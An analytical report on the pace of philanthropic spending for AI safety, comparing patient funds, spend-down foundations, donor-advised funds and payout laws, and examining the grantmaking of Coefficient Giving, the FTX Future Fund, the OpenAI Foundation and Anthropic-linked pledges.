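The managers had also drifted from Franklin's purpose. Boston stopped lending to craftsmen and put most of the money into what Yenawine, quoted by DeLeon, called "a savings company for the rich". Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, though in the last 50 years mostly for home mortgages. Boston's fund strayed further from Franklin's instructions and ended up with more than twice as much money as Philadelphia's.

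### A fund waiting for an emergency

The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge launched in 2021 with $1 million, has no set date for spending its money. It keeps the money in a global share index fund until its managers, who include Trammell, decide that an extraordinary need or opportunity has arisen. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page listed $3.25 million of investments in November 2026.

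Until such a moment comes, the fund grants less than 1% of its money a year to stay in practice. In 2025 it gave $5,393, about 0.17% of its current size, to METR for measuring how fast AI is advancing. Founders Pledge pays the fund's running costs.

At $10 million, the fund will consider a wider range of investments. It will become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. To have $10 million by late 2031, it needs to grow by about 25% a year, which will probably take new donations. With 5% returns and no new donations, it would take 70 years to reach $100 million.

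Inside Philanthropy (2021) called it "jarring" that a new fund planned to spend almost nothing for a long time when the wealthy were already slow to give. But the fund is tiny, and most of the money that concerns such critics is being held without any plan.

### Foundations with a closing date

Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, created the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and secretly gave it nearly all his wealth. In 2002 its board decided to spend everything and close. Atlantic made its last grants 14 years later, in 2016, and closed in 2020, having given away about $8 billion.

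A closing date forces a foundation to give away its money, but the organisations it funds may still spend it slowly. Atlantic put more than $600 million into fellowships for people working on health and inequality, and designed them to run for decades after it closed.

A foundation with a closing date can also lose its money before that date. Julius Rosenwald, the head of the retailer Sears, ordered his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. The fund held mostly Sears shares, which lost most of their value in the Depression, and for a time it struggled to pay the grants it had promised. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died. AI safety funders who hold AI shares face the same risk.

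The Gates Foundation is the largest foundation with a closing date. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that it would close at the end of 2045 after spending $200 billion over 20 years, about twice what it had given in its first 25. It had planned to continue for 20 years after his death. A fixed date suits a foundation that works mainly on health and poverty, because other donors can take over the remaining work, but an AI safety foundation that closed in 2045 might miss the years that mattered most.

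### Donor-advised funds

Money in a donor-advised fund must go to charity, but not by any set date or to any set cause. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, expect most people who get rich from AI to use one. An employee can transfer shares to the fund before the company goes public and then put off the grants indefinitely. The firms that run these funds usually charge fees based on the balance, so they earn more when donors wait.

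American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. That is five times the minimum rate for foundations, and faster than the 10.4% that suited a logarithmic funder with a seven-year median timeline. But many accounts could still be dormant. If all accounts were the same size, the rate would also be 25% if a quarter of them paid out everything and the rest paid nothing. A substantial part of the payouts also goes from one donor-advised fund to another, so that money has not yet reached a working charity.

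Allardice and Goldberg both have an interest in the subject. Allardice runs GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and would benefit if donors gave sooner. Goldberg founded Founders Pledge, which offers its own donor-advised funds and runs the Patient Philanthropy Fund. The two positions are compatible because a donor can object to money that sits idle by default and still support a fund whose managers are watching for the right moment to spend.

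Public promises bind donors even less. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge make a non-binding promise to give away at least half their wealth. *Slow Philanthropy*, an essay by Jeffrey Bradach of the Bridgespan Group, a nonprofit that advises donors and charities, cites research which found that fewer than half of the signatories who have died kept the promise. Only one living family, the Arnolds, had already given away half. Bradach cautions that bequests are hard to trace and that most signatories still have time. He also reports that American households with at least $500 million give away 1.2% of their assets a year.

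### How often funds lose their money or their aims

The table shows how likely the money is to survive under three rough estimates of the yearly risk of waiting, if each risk stays constant.

| Risk | Yearly estimate | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide seizure | 0.05% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |
| Drift or seizure at a long-lived institution | 0.5% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
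| Value drift in an individual donor | 10% | 59% | 12% | Not applicable |

The first estimate comes from stock market records for 23 major countries between 1900 and 2018. Only Russia and China seized investors' assets nationwide, both after communist revolutions. Two cases are too few to support a precise rate, and the count excludes seizures from a single person, company or foundation. A donor whose wealth is in a single AI company is more exposed to that kind of seizure.

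The 0.5% is Trammell's "very tentative" figure. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it came from a cursory look at institutions founded over the past thousand years. He left out family trusts, which had done badly, because he thought a large charitable foundation would not resemble one. Institutions that failed early are also less likely to appear in the historical record, so the true rate could be higher.

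It is often unclear whether an institution has drifted from its founder's aims. A charity founded about 400 years ago still helps poor Scots in London. Trammell pointed out that nobody knows whether its founder cared about Scots in particular or saw their poverty as an urgent problem of the time. If the founder wanted to relieve the worst poverty in London, the charity may have failed by keeping to its rules.

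The 10% for individuals comes from small surveys of people in effective altruism. One analysis found that about 60% were still involved after four or five years, and a poll of one person's contacts found 45% after five. These figures imply yearly losses of 11% to 15%, slightly more than the usual estimate. But people who leave the community may still support its causes, and another survey found that wealthier people drifted less.

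A fund may also become a more tempting target as it grows. Trammell's example was the waqf, a permanent endowment under Islamic law. He recalled that waqfs came to own roughly 10% to 25% of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire before governments or the First World War destroyed many of them. He suggested dividing the money among many independent funds, though a government could still change the law for all of them at once.

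Uncertainty about the yearly risk of losing a fund makes waiting look better than the average risk would suggest. If the risk is certainly 1%, the fund has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of survival is 57%, because the fund is sure to survive if the risk is zero.

### Should the law set a minimum?

Trammell applies his model of patient and impatient funders to legal payout minimums. Impatient donors already fund a cause's early years, so a law that makes patient donors spend during those years adds money when it is least scarce. At a 5% return, $1 billion left untouched for a century becomes about $131 billion. If the fund must pay out 5% at the start of each year, it grants $4.4 billion over the century and has $779 million left at the end. This is a very large loss for a donor who thinks the distant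 future will be badly short of money.

He told Wiblin and colleagues that charitable trusts in Britain and the United States can avoid the 5% rule. But US tax law treats most charitable trusts with only a few donors as private foundations, so the rule usually applies to them too. A proposal for a similar minimum in Britain failed in the decade before 2020.

Supporters of minimum payouts reply that taxpayers subsidise the gift immediately and should not have to wait indefinitely for the benefit. That argument is incomplete, since the delayed gift may also be larger. A better argument is that the people who manage the money gain from keeping it. A permanent foundation gives its staff permanent jobs, and an account that never empties keeps paying fees. The law article *The Quick Spending and the Dead* (2021) calls these conflicts of interest the "agency costs" of perpetual philanthropy.

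In 2021, US senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced a bill setting payout requirements for donor-advised funds, which then held about $150 billion, half of today's total. A flat minimum would apply equally to Trammell's patient donor and to a donor who forgets to give. Allardice and Goldberg note that reform proposals have usually targeted accounts dormant for years. A law could require the owners of such accounts to make grants or publish a plan that includes what they are waiting for, which a serious patient donor could easily do.

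A 5% minimum would make little difference to a funder that expects AI soon and thinks money will be useless afterwards, since it should already be spending faster than that. The minimum mainly restricts funders that expect AI to arrive late or think money will stay useful afterwards.

### Arrival in five, twenty or a hundred years

Suppose each vehicle starts with $1 billion, earns 5% a year after inflation and makes its grants at the start of each year. The spend-down foundation grants the same amount every year for 20 years. Each cell shows the total granted before AI arrives, then the amount left.

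| Vehicle | AI after 5 years | AI after 20 years | AI after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual foundation paying 5% | $249 million; $988 million | $977 million; $951 million | $4.4 billion; $779 million |
| Fund locked for 100 years | $0; $1.3 billion | $0; $2.7 billion | $0; $131 billion |
| Waiting fund granting 1% | $54 million; $1.2 billion | $296 million; $2.2 billion | $11.9 billion; $48 billion |
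| 20-year spend-down | $382 million; $833 million | $1.5 billion; $0 | $1.5 billion; $0 |
| Donor-advised fund paying 25% | $820 million; $303 million | $1.2 billion; $8 million | $1.2 billion; $0 |

If AI arrives in five years, the donor-advised fund will have paid out the most, although its donor hasn't committed to keep paying out 25%. The 20-year foundation will still have most of its money, because its closing date is much too late. A foundation that closed after five years would grant about $220 million a year, but Atlantic's experience suggests that few organisations could spend that much well without building up to it first.

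If AI arrives in 20 years, the spend-down foundation will have granted all its money just in time. That is partly luck, because if AI took 22 years, the foundation would have no money for the last two. The waiting fund could do more than any other vehicle if its managers foresaw AI's arrival a few years ahead, but very little if they didn't.

The locked fund's $131 billion after a century depends heavily on the 5% return. At the 1.6% that Franklin's funds might have earned, it would have about $4.9 billion. Trammell also estimates a 39% chance that the fund would have lost its money or its aims by then.

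A donor who is unsure of the date can split the money between spending now and waiting. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* describes two hypothetical donors worried about AI. Alex expects advanced AI to resemble today's systems and thinks current safety work is promising, so he or she puts 80% into a fund that spends now and 20% into one that waits. Bo expects advanced AI to work differently and arrive with little warning, and does the reverse. Today's most capable systems still rely on machine learning, which favours Alex's split. Bo's expectation of little warning is also an awkward reason to wait, because a fund that gets no warning can't spend in time.

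### A rule tied to AI progress

A waiting fund could start spending when AI reaches a set level of ability rather than on a set date. MacAskill and Davidson's proposed foundations for the intelligence explosion would need such a rule. The rule would have to use a measure that outsiders can check, such as METR's time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. AI companies may have much stronger systems than the public can test, so the fund would also need access to private results or a threshold low enough to allow for the gap.

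The threshold has to leave time to act. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would go from a week of work to a month of work in about eight months. That is less time than many funders need to assess a large grant, and far less than the 18 years Boston took to open Franklin's school. The fund should therefore decide in advance who can approve grants, which organisations could use the money and which assets it would sell first. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's managers get some practice from making small yearly grants, but granting $5,000 is poor preparation for granting $500 million.

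Relying on a single threshold is also risky because tests become outdated and AI might become dangerous without passing them. A fund could instead spend 5% a year at first, 20% a year after one threshold, and everything within two years after a second. After a false alarm at the first threshold, a $1 billion fund would grant an extra $150 million early in a year, which would still do some good, whereas failing to notice that dangerous AI has arrived could waste nearly the whole fund.

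Trustees who apply the rule may have reasons to deny that a threshold has been met if they own AI shares or work for an AI company. The fund's charter could let a simple majority start spending early but require a unanimous vote to delay spending once an independent panel has declared the threshold met. It could also set a date by which spending must begin even if no threshold has been met. A donor-advised fund can't easily provide any of these safeguards, because the donor only advises and the charity that runs the account makes the final decision.

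## How fast Coefficient Giving has spent on AI safety

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety and made its first grants in the field in 2015. Most of the money for the grants it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its AI safety grants grew slowly for most of a decade, but they are expected to rise from $168 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion in 2026.

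### Yearly grants since 2015

The public grants database is the main record of the early years. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021. The line rises by about $9 million a year after adjusting for inflation. The actual totals fluctuated around the line because the database records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded. For example, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* mentions an $11 million grant in 2021 that covered five years of work at one research centre.

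| Year | AI safety grants | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $3 million | Grilo's trend line, in 2020 dollars |
| 2018 | about $31 million | Grilo's trend line, in 2020 dollars |
| 2021 | about $59 million | Grilo's trend line, in 2020 dollars |
| 2023 | $46 million | Outside count from the database |
| 2024 | $168 million | Own total for technical safety, security and field-building |
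| 2025 | $351 million | Own total, same categories |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | Own forecast, same categories |

The last three figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026). Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

Much of the apparent jump between 2023 and 2024 probably comes from counting more kinds of work. A comment under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the 2024 total at only $63.6 million, based on grant data. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the grant database also generally leaves out grants that other donors pay for. Spending on technical research alone, which gives a cleaner comparison, rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

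Forecasters did not expect such fast growth. In 2022 Grilo extrapolated the trend to $105 million in 2025, and Metaculus forecasters expected about $70 million.

The totals since 2024 are commitments, and the money can take years to reach the people who do the work. If Coefficient Giving paid each year's commitments in two equal annual installments, it would pay out about $675 million in 2026.

### What share of the fortune this is

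Calculating a spending rate also requires a figure for the donors' assets. The funding overview puts Moskovitz's wealth at more than $12 billion but gives no date for the estimate. A figure for personal wealth probably leaves out money he has already given to Good Ventures. It may also leave out the couple's Anthropic stake, which is worth billions of dollars and now belongs to a nonprofit.

Dividing AI grants by the whole $12 billion makes the rate look low, because Good Ventures also pays for global health, animal welfare and other causes. The table therefore gives two alternatives. One assumes half the fortune is for AI safety, which is a guess. The other assumes 12%, AI safety's share of the $2.8 billion Open Philanthropy had granted by the time of the overview.

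| Year | Share of $12 billion | Share of $6 billion (half for AI) | Share of $1.4 billion (12% for AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2024 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 2025 | 2.9% | 5.9% | 24% |
| 2026 | 8.3% | 17% | 69% |

The 12% assumption no longer makes sense in 2026, because that year's commitments alone would use up more than two thirds of the AI money. The donors must now intend to spend a larger share of their fortune on AI safety than they did in the past.

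The early pace looks reasonable by the organisation's forecast at the time. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. A 10% chance implies a hazard of about 0.5% a year. For a funder with logarithmic value, a δ of 0.5% and no use for money after transformative AI arrives, the best spending rate is about 1% a year.

By 2022 the median Metaculus forecast was 2040, which implied a best spending rate of more than 4%. But if half the fortune was for AI safety, the actual rate in 2023 was 0.8%. On the same assumption, the 2026 rate is 17%, which would suit a funder whose median forecast is a little over four years away, close to the current Metaculus forecast. Counting payments instead of commitments lowers the 2026 rate to about 11%.

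Looking at total giving to all causes avoids having to divide the fortune among them. Berger wrote in March 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending it needed to give everything away in its founders' lifetimes. Moskovitz is 42, according to the article Jacobine reposted. If $12 billion earns 5% a year and has to last 40 years, the required spending is about $670 million a year, or 5.6% of the starting fund.

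Commitments in 2026 are much higher. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's charities from $175 million to $1 billion. With AI safety and biosecurity included, the total is at least $2.15 billion. Even if other donors paid a fifth of that, Good Ventures would be committing 14% of $12 billion in one year. So either the donors have much more than $12 billion or they are spending far faster than a lifetime plan requires.

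### How it decides whether a grant is good enough

Coefficient Giving tries to make an extra dollar do about the same amount of good in each of its funds. Applied over time, this means comparing each grant with the last dollar the donors will ever spend. A grant is worth making now only if they expect it to do more good than that last dollar, even when they have plenty of money left to spend.

Suppose the last dollar is expected to do one unit of good, and the good done grows with the logarithm of spending. If a market crash halves the fortune, the donors will have half as much to spend at the end. The last dollar will then do two units of good, so the bar for every grant doubles. If new donors are about to triple spending on the cause, the last dollar will do a third of a unit, and the bar falls by two thirds.

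Short timelines also lower the bar. If the donors plan to spend the last dollar in 20 years and the median arrival of AI is seven years away, they have only a 14% chance of spending it before AI arrives.

Open Philanthropy raised its bar for grants after the crash of 2022. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported that its assets had fallen by about half before recovering. FTX's collapse in November 2022 removed another large funder of the same causes. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on long-term risks, including AI, and resumed early in 2023 with the higher bar. It later decided to expand its work on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

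The rule can also lead to more spending. Coefficient Giving made a larger commitment to GiveWell in 2026 because it expects much more philanthropic money later. In AI safety, it says it is finding more projects worth funding and approving them faster. It still expects to refuse many good proposals, so the larger total doesn't prove that it has lowered its bar for funding.

Staff can apply the rule only to projects that someone has proposed. Coefficient Giving says many of its best grants turned out to be far above the bar, but only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect built the organisation. A funder that just waits for proposals could therefore conclude that good opportunities are scarce when the shortage is of people to create them.

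### Why it now thinks it was too slow

In the early years the field was short of researchers and clear ideas about what to do. Open Philanthropy mostly funded training and new research centres. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and each cohort now has around 100.

This example supports both sides of the argument about patience. Starting an important organisation took very little money, so Open Philanthropy did not need to spend 5% of a fortune in 2019. But the grant would have been much less useful if Open Philanthropy had saved the $250,000 until 2026. The case is also unusually successful, so the record of all the small grants from that period would be better evidence.

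Open Philanthropy spent roughly $50 million on technical safety research in 2024, a rate that Berger wrote was too slow. He gave two main reasons for the slow pace. The organisation had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and one search for an experienced outsider had failed. It had also been disappointed by earlier technical grants, and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making such research more useful by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems. Berger thought it had probably also been too slow to hire people to work on AI information security, such as preventing the theft of AI models.

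Lack of money can't explain the delay. To spend as much on technical research in 2024 as it did in 2025, Open Philanthropy would have needed another $111 million, less than 1% of a $12 billion fortune. A higher spending target would have changed little without more grantmakers and a different view of the research.

In the same post, Berger wrote that whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI risks was a "central (and open) question". The answer depended partly on whether enough good projects could use the money quickly. Open Philanthropy had already invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical research and simplified its process for approving them. These changes helped it make more than 200 technical grants in 2025.

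### The expansion in 2026

Even in March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, though it said Good Ventures was eager to give faster. Helping to start new organisations takes far more staff time per dollar than enlarging existing grants. Coefficient Giving was willing to accept slower growth in 2026 if that produced organisations able to use much more money in 2027 and 2028.

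Six months later, Coefficient Giving expected to nearly triple its AI commitments. It gave two reasons for speeding up. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants had come to expect transformative AI sooner, because of rapid technical progress, AI agents that write software, and AI companies' revenue growth. Coefficient Giving also expected many new donors. It argued that money received now is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

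The second reason does not depend on short timelines. A funder that expected AI in 2050 could still want to build organisations before the new donors arrive. Coefficient Giving likewise says most of its AI work would be worth doing even if AI takes longer, and only one of its teams plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years.

Coefficient Giving sped up partly by making larger grants. It made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, the latter more than double what Epoch had received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years.

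Approvals have become faster too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for him 12 days after their first conversation.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, an alignment research nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that Resolution started in June and announced the grant in July. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Of the total, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

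Resolution plans to combine researchers with AI systems that do part of the theoretical work. It argues that now is the time to automate alignment research because the best AI systems can already make real progress on theory. This supports Manifund's reply to MacAskill that donors can already put AI labour to good use. But that labour may still become much cheaper or better, so Resolution's results won't show whether donors could have bought more by saving their money.

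In September Coefficient Giving also launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety organisations. It compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have incident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. Coefficient Giving thinks the main shortage is of talented founders, so it pays talent scouts, offers a bounty for referring successful founders, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organisations. It particularly hopes to attract staff from leading AI companies.

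Tailwind is meant to fill the gap in the last-dollar rule by creating proposals as well as judging them. But founders need years to show results, so a funder with a median AI timeline of 2030 can't run many rounds of such a programme before AI arrives.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on its impact. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about 70 staff working on AI safety there. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, that will be about $14 million per person, including those who don't investigate grants.

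### Criticism from both directions

In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that AI safety funders were spending at most 3% of their money a year. Based on their model, they favoured 5% to 35%. This was implicitly a criticism of Open Philanthropy, the largest of those funders. Berger's admission supports part of the criticism, but he blamed hiring and a mistaken view of technical research rather than a decision to save too much. The organisation reached the bottom of Cook and Corlouer's range in 2025 if half of its $12 billion is for AI, but would still have been below it if the whole fortune was available for AI.

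MacAskill and Davidson share the opposite worry, that money can arrive faster than a field can use it well. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments will nearly triple in 2026, while the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by about 26% a year. If the number of researchers keeps growing at that rate, commitments per researcher will more than double.

Some of the extra money will buy computing power, which can increase research without adding people, and some will raise salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to pay more so they can compete for talent, and Resolution says it pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer. Higher pay can attract a researcher who would otherwise have joined an AI company. But most of a general pay rise goes to people who would have done the same work anyway, and smaller nonprofits with other funders may lose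 staff to organisations that can pay more.

Large grants also give a few people more control over the field's decisions. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so a change in the foundation's priorities could threaten Resolution's survival. Coefficient Giving acknowledges the risk of thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors. It hopes to stay open to ideas from grantees, who often know more about their own work.

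Long before its budget grew, Coefficient Giving also warned in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early case for entering the field, that publicity about AI risk could lead to inaccurate media coverage and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. In 2025 Berger wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to the political backlash against them, and noted that the first version of a Californian AI safety bill had mobilised some thoughtful opponents. Spending faster on advocacy could repeat this mistake on a larger scale, though this danger hardly applies to grants for mathematical research.

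Coefficient Giving replies that it puts impact ahead of moving money and doesn't think every organisation should grow. Its argument about preparing for new donors also partly addresses the worry about distortion, because an organisation that starts growing in 2026 will have to expand less abruptly if much more money arrives in 2028. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million also offer some protection, because Coefficient Giving can keep some of that money for something else if Resolution can't find enough good researchers or doesn't need the computing power.

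## How fast other AI safety funders have spent

In February 2022, the new FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and up to $1 billion if it found enough good projects. This was more than four years before Coefficient Giving expected to commit $1 billion to AI safety in a single year.

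### The FTX Future Fund

By the end of June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, for work on AI, pandemics and other long-term concerns. It tried three ways of choosing what to fund.

| Who found the projects | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call for applications | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
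| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Regrantors were part-time grantmakers with budgets of $250,000 to several million dollars each, according to Longterm Wiki. Together they had more than $100 million to spend in six months, and about halfway through they had spent less than a third of it. This is the closest anyone has come to testing Manifund's idea of putting $100 million into regranting. It suggests that outsiders can find projects quickly, but the fund closed before it could learn much about how well those projects turned out.

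Even this pace was slow relative to Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook and Corlouer's figures imply that he had more than $16 billion, so spending $132 million in four months is an annual rate of at most 2.5%. Spending the full $1 billion would have been about 6%, near the bottom of their model's recommended range.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Grantees who had hired people or left jobs because of those promises had to look for other money just as Open Philanthropy was raising its standards for grants.

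Grantees could also lose money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover charitable gifts, and Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million. Paying several years of a grant in advance protects an organisation if the donor's shares crash, but may not if the money turns out to belong to someone else.

Slower grantmaking would not have saved the fund, because creditors would have claimed whatever it had left. Grantees were harmed because they relied on promises backed by one man's holdings. They could have limited the harm by hiring only as cash arrived, though they would then have grown more slowly.

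### Tallinn and the smaller funders

In 2020, Jaan Tallinn pledged to make yearly grants worth at least 20,000 times each year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency he held. The pledge required about $24 million in 2023, when he gave $44 million, and about $42 million in 2024, when he gave $51 million. Much of this money went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Tallinn's formula kept him from promising money he might not have. But it lowered the minimum whenever the price of ether fell, which was also when other technology donors were likely to be poorer. The minimum also did not depend on AI timelines, so a forecast that AI would arrive five years sooner would not have raised it.

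The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has no large endowment and spends what donors send it, so its pace depends on fundraising. When money was short in 2023, Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other donors, and it had only six people making AI grants in November 2025.

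The Navigation Fund shows how long it can take to start spending an endowment. Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave it about $1 billion. It granted $4 million in its first year and more than $60 million in 2025, roughly 6% of the original endowment, across several causes including AI safety. A funder whose grants have logarithmic value and whose median timeline is seven years should spend about 10% a year from the start, but few new foundations have the staff to do that.

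### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns about a quarter of the company. In the Asterisk conversation, Berger estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's donors had perhaps $400 billion between them, roughly half of it the foundation's.

In October 2025 the foundation promised $25 billion, with no deadline, for curing diseases and for "AI resilience" (helping society withstand the dangers of AI). Two months later, in its first large round of grants, it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits for purposes such as teaching people about AI and widening economic opportunity.

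It has also pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is a lot for a new grantmaker, but only 0.5% of $200 billion. That rate suits a funder that expects its money to stay just as useful after transformative AI. OpenAI's own plans suggest spending much faster, since Sam Altman said in 2025 that the company aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The law doesn't currently require the foundation to spend faster, because it counts as a public charity. Berger suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. The 5% rule would then require it to spend about $10 billion a year, ten times the 2026 pledge. Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist in the same conversation, pointed out that the foundation could legally meet its $1 billion pledge by paying into a donor-advised fund. Berger doubted it would do so.

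### What Anthropic's listing made available

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 18 November 2026 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. That money is not charitable, but the listing gave donors' shares a public price and set the dates when donors can start selling most of them.

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of charitable money. The table values them at the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

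| Pool | Value | Status | When most of it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares sit in a company that Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's match | $70 billion | Pledged | By mid-May 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledge | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Part around mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November |

The total is about $262 billion and changes by roughly $3 billion for every dollar the share price moves. The co-founders' part was worth about $79 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). By the listing it was worth $112 billion, although nobody had promised a larger percentage.

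The Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of Anthropic. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, and the first increase would come at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the fund is a limited liability company rather than a charity so that it can switch between kinds of giving. It might give to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. This structure also exempts the fund from the 5% payout rule.

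About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. The match gives staff a strong reason to pledge shares, but not necessarily to grant the money quickly, because they can put the shares in donor-advised funds and decide on grants later.

Very little of this money has reached a working charity. In November Anthropic promised $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Canelakes reports that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes. So 1% of the pledge had been spent, none of it on AI safety.

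Anthropic's other recent commitments include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI. The US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder also plans to give to a savings programme for American children, the Associated Press reported.

### Forecasts of $37 billion to $40 billion a year

Ransohoff multiplies $370 billion of philanthropic assets by 10% annual spending to get $37 billion a year. Berger rounds the assets up to $400 billion and gets about $40 billion. Both forecasts use the same calculation with slightly different inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, since Anthropic's donors will each decide for themselves.

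The 10% rate is the less certain input. Reich says even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. That figure covers the rich in general, while Ransohoff's applies to people who have already set money aside for charity, so the two aren't quite comparable. But the co-founders can still change their minds, so the lower figure may be a fair guide to some of their money. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) predicts that the new wealth will be less transformative than its enthusiasts think.

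Reich also says the forecast could be too low, because people who expect a world of abundance within ten or twenty years have good reason to spend before it arrives. He thinks new giving could reach $50 billion or even $100 billion a year at the upper end.

Neither forecast includes an estimate of how much will go to AI safety. The next table starts from $370 billion and shows how much AI safety would receive each year under different assumptions.

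| Yearly spending rate | All causes | If AI safety gets 1% | If AI safety gets 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $56 million | $830 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $185 million | $2.8 billion |
| 10% | $37 billion | $370 million | $5.6 billion |

The highest figure is a hundred times the lowest. In four of the six cases, AI safety would get less than the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

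Other causes are already competing for the money. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for global health and development, including a plan to create and distribute new vaccines, and argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year well. Farm animal charities have reached AI workers directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered to match $250,000 of donations to FarmKind, which raises money for farm animal charities, and that donors claimed the whole match in under two days. He and a colleague then began holding dinners at AI companies about factory farming.

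### Do funders spend as if they believed their timelines?

Assuming money becomes useless when transformative AI arrives, spending the 1% to 1.5% a year that Reich describes suits a funder whose value from spending is logarithmic only if its median estimate for that arrival is 70 to 140 years away. Almost no one who works at an AI company expects it to take that long.

The mismatch is clearest for Anthropic's co-founders. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though he said it might take much longer. If it took two years, it would arrive about two months after the last of the co-founders' shares become available. In the same essay he discussed their plan to give away most of their wealth, but they have not yet decided when.

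Donors can't sell during a lockup, so some of the delay is outside their control, but waiting after it ends could add more risk. At the Metaculus hazard rate of 18% a year, there is a 16% chance that AI arrives during a one-year lockup. If the money then sits in a donor-advised fund for five more years, the total chance rises to 66%. Donors who believe in short timelines should use the lockup to hire advisers and choose grantees, so that they can start giving on the day they can sell.

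Anthropic's co-founders could also make part of their pledges binding now. A funder with cash, such as Coefficient Giving, could then pay for more projects in 2027 and let Anthropic's donors take over the cost in 2028. Neither side would give more in total, but the field would get the money a year earlier. As long as the co-founders can revoke their pledges, a funder that spent its reserves this way would risk having to pay the 2028 costs itself.

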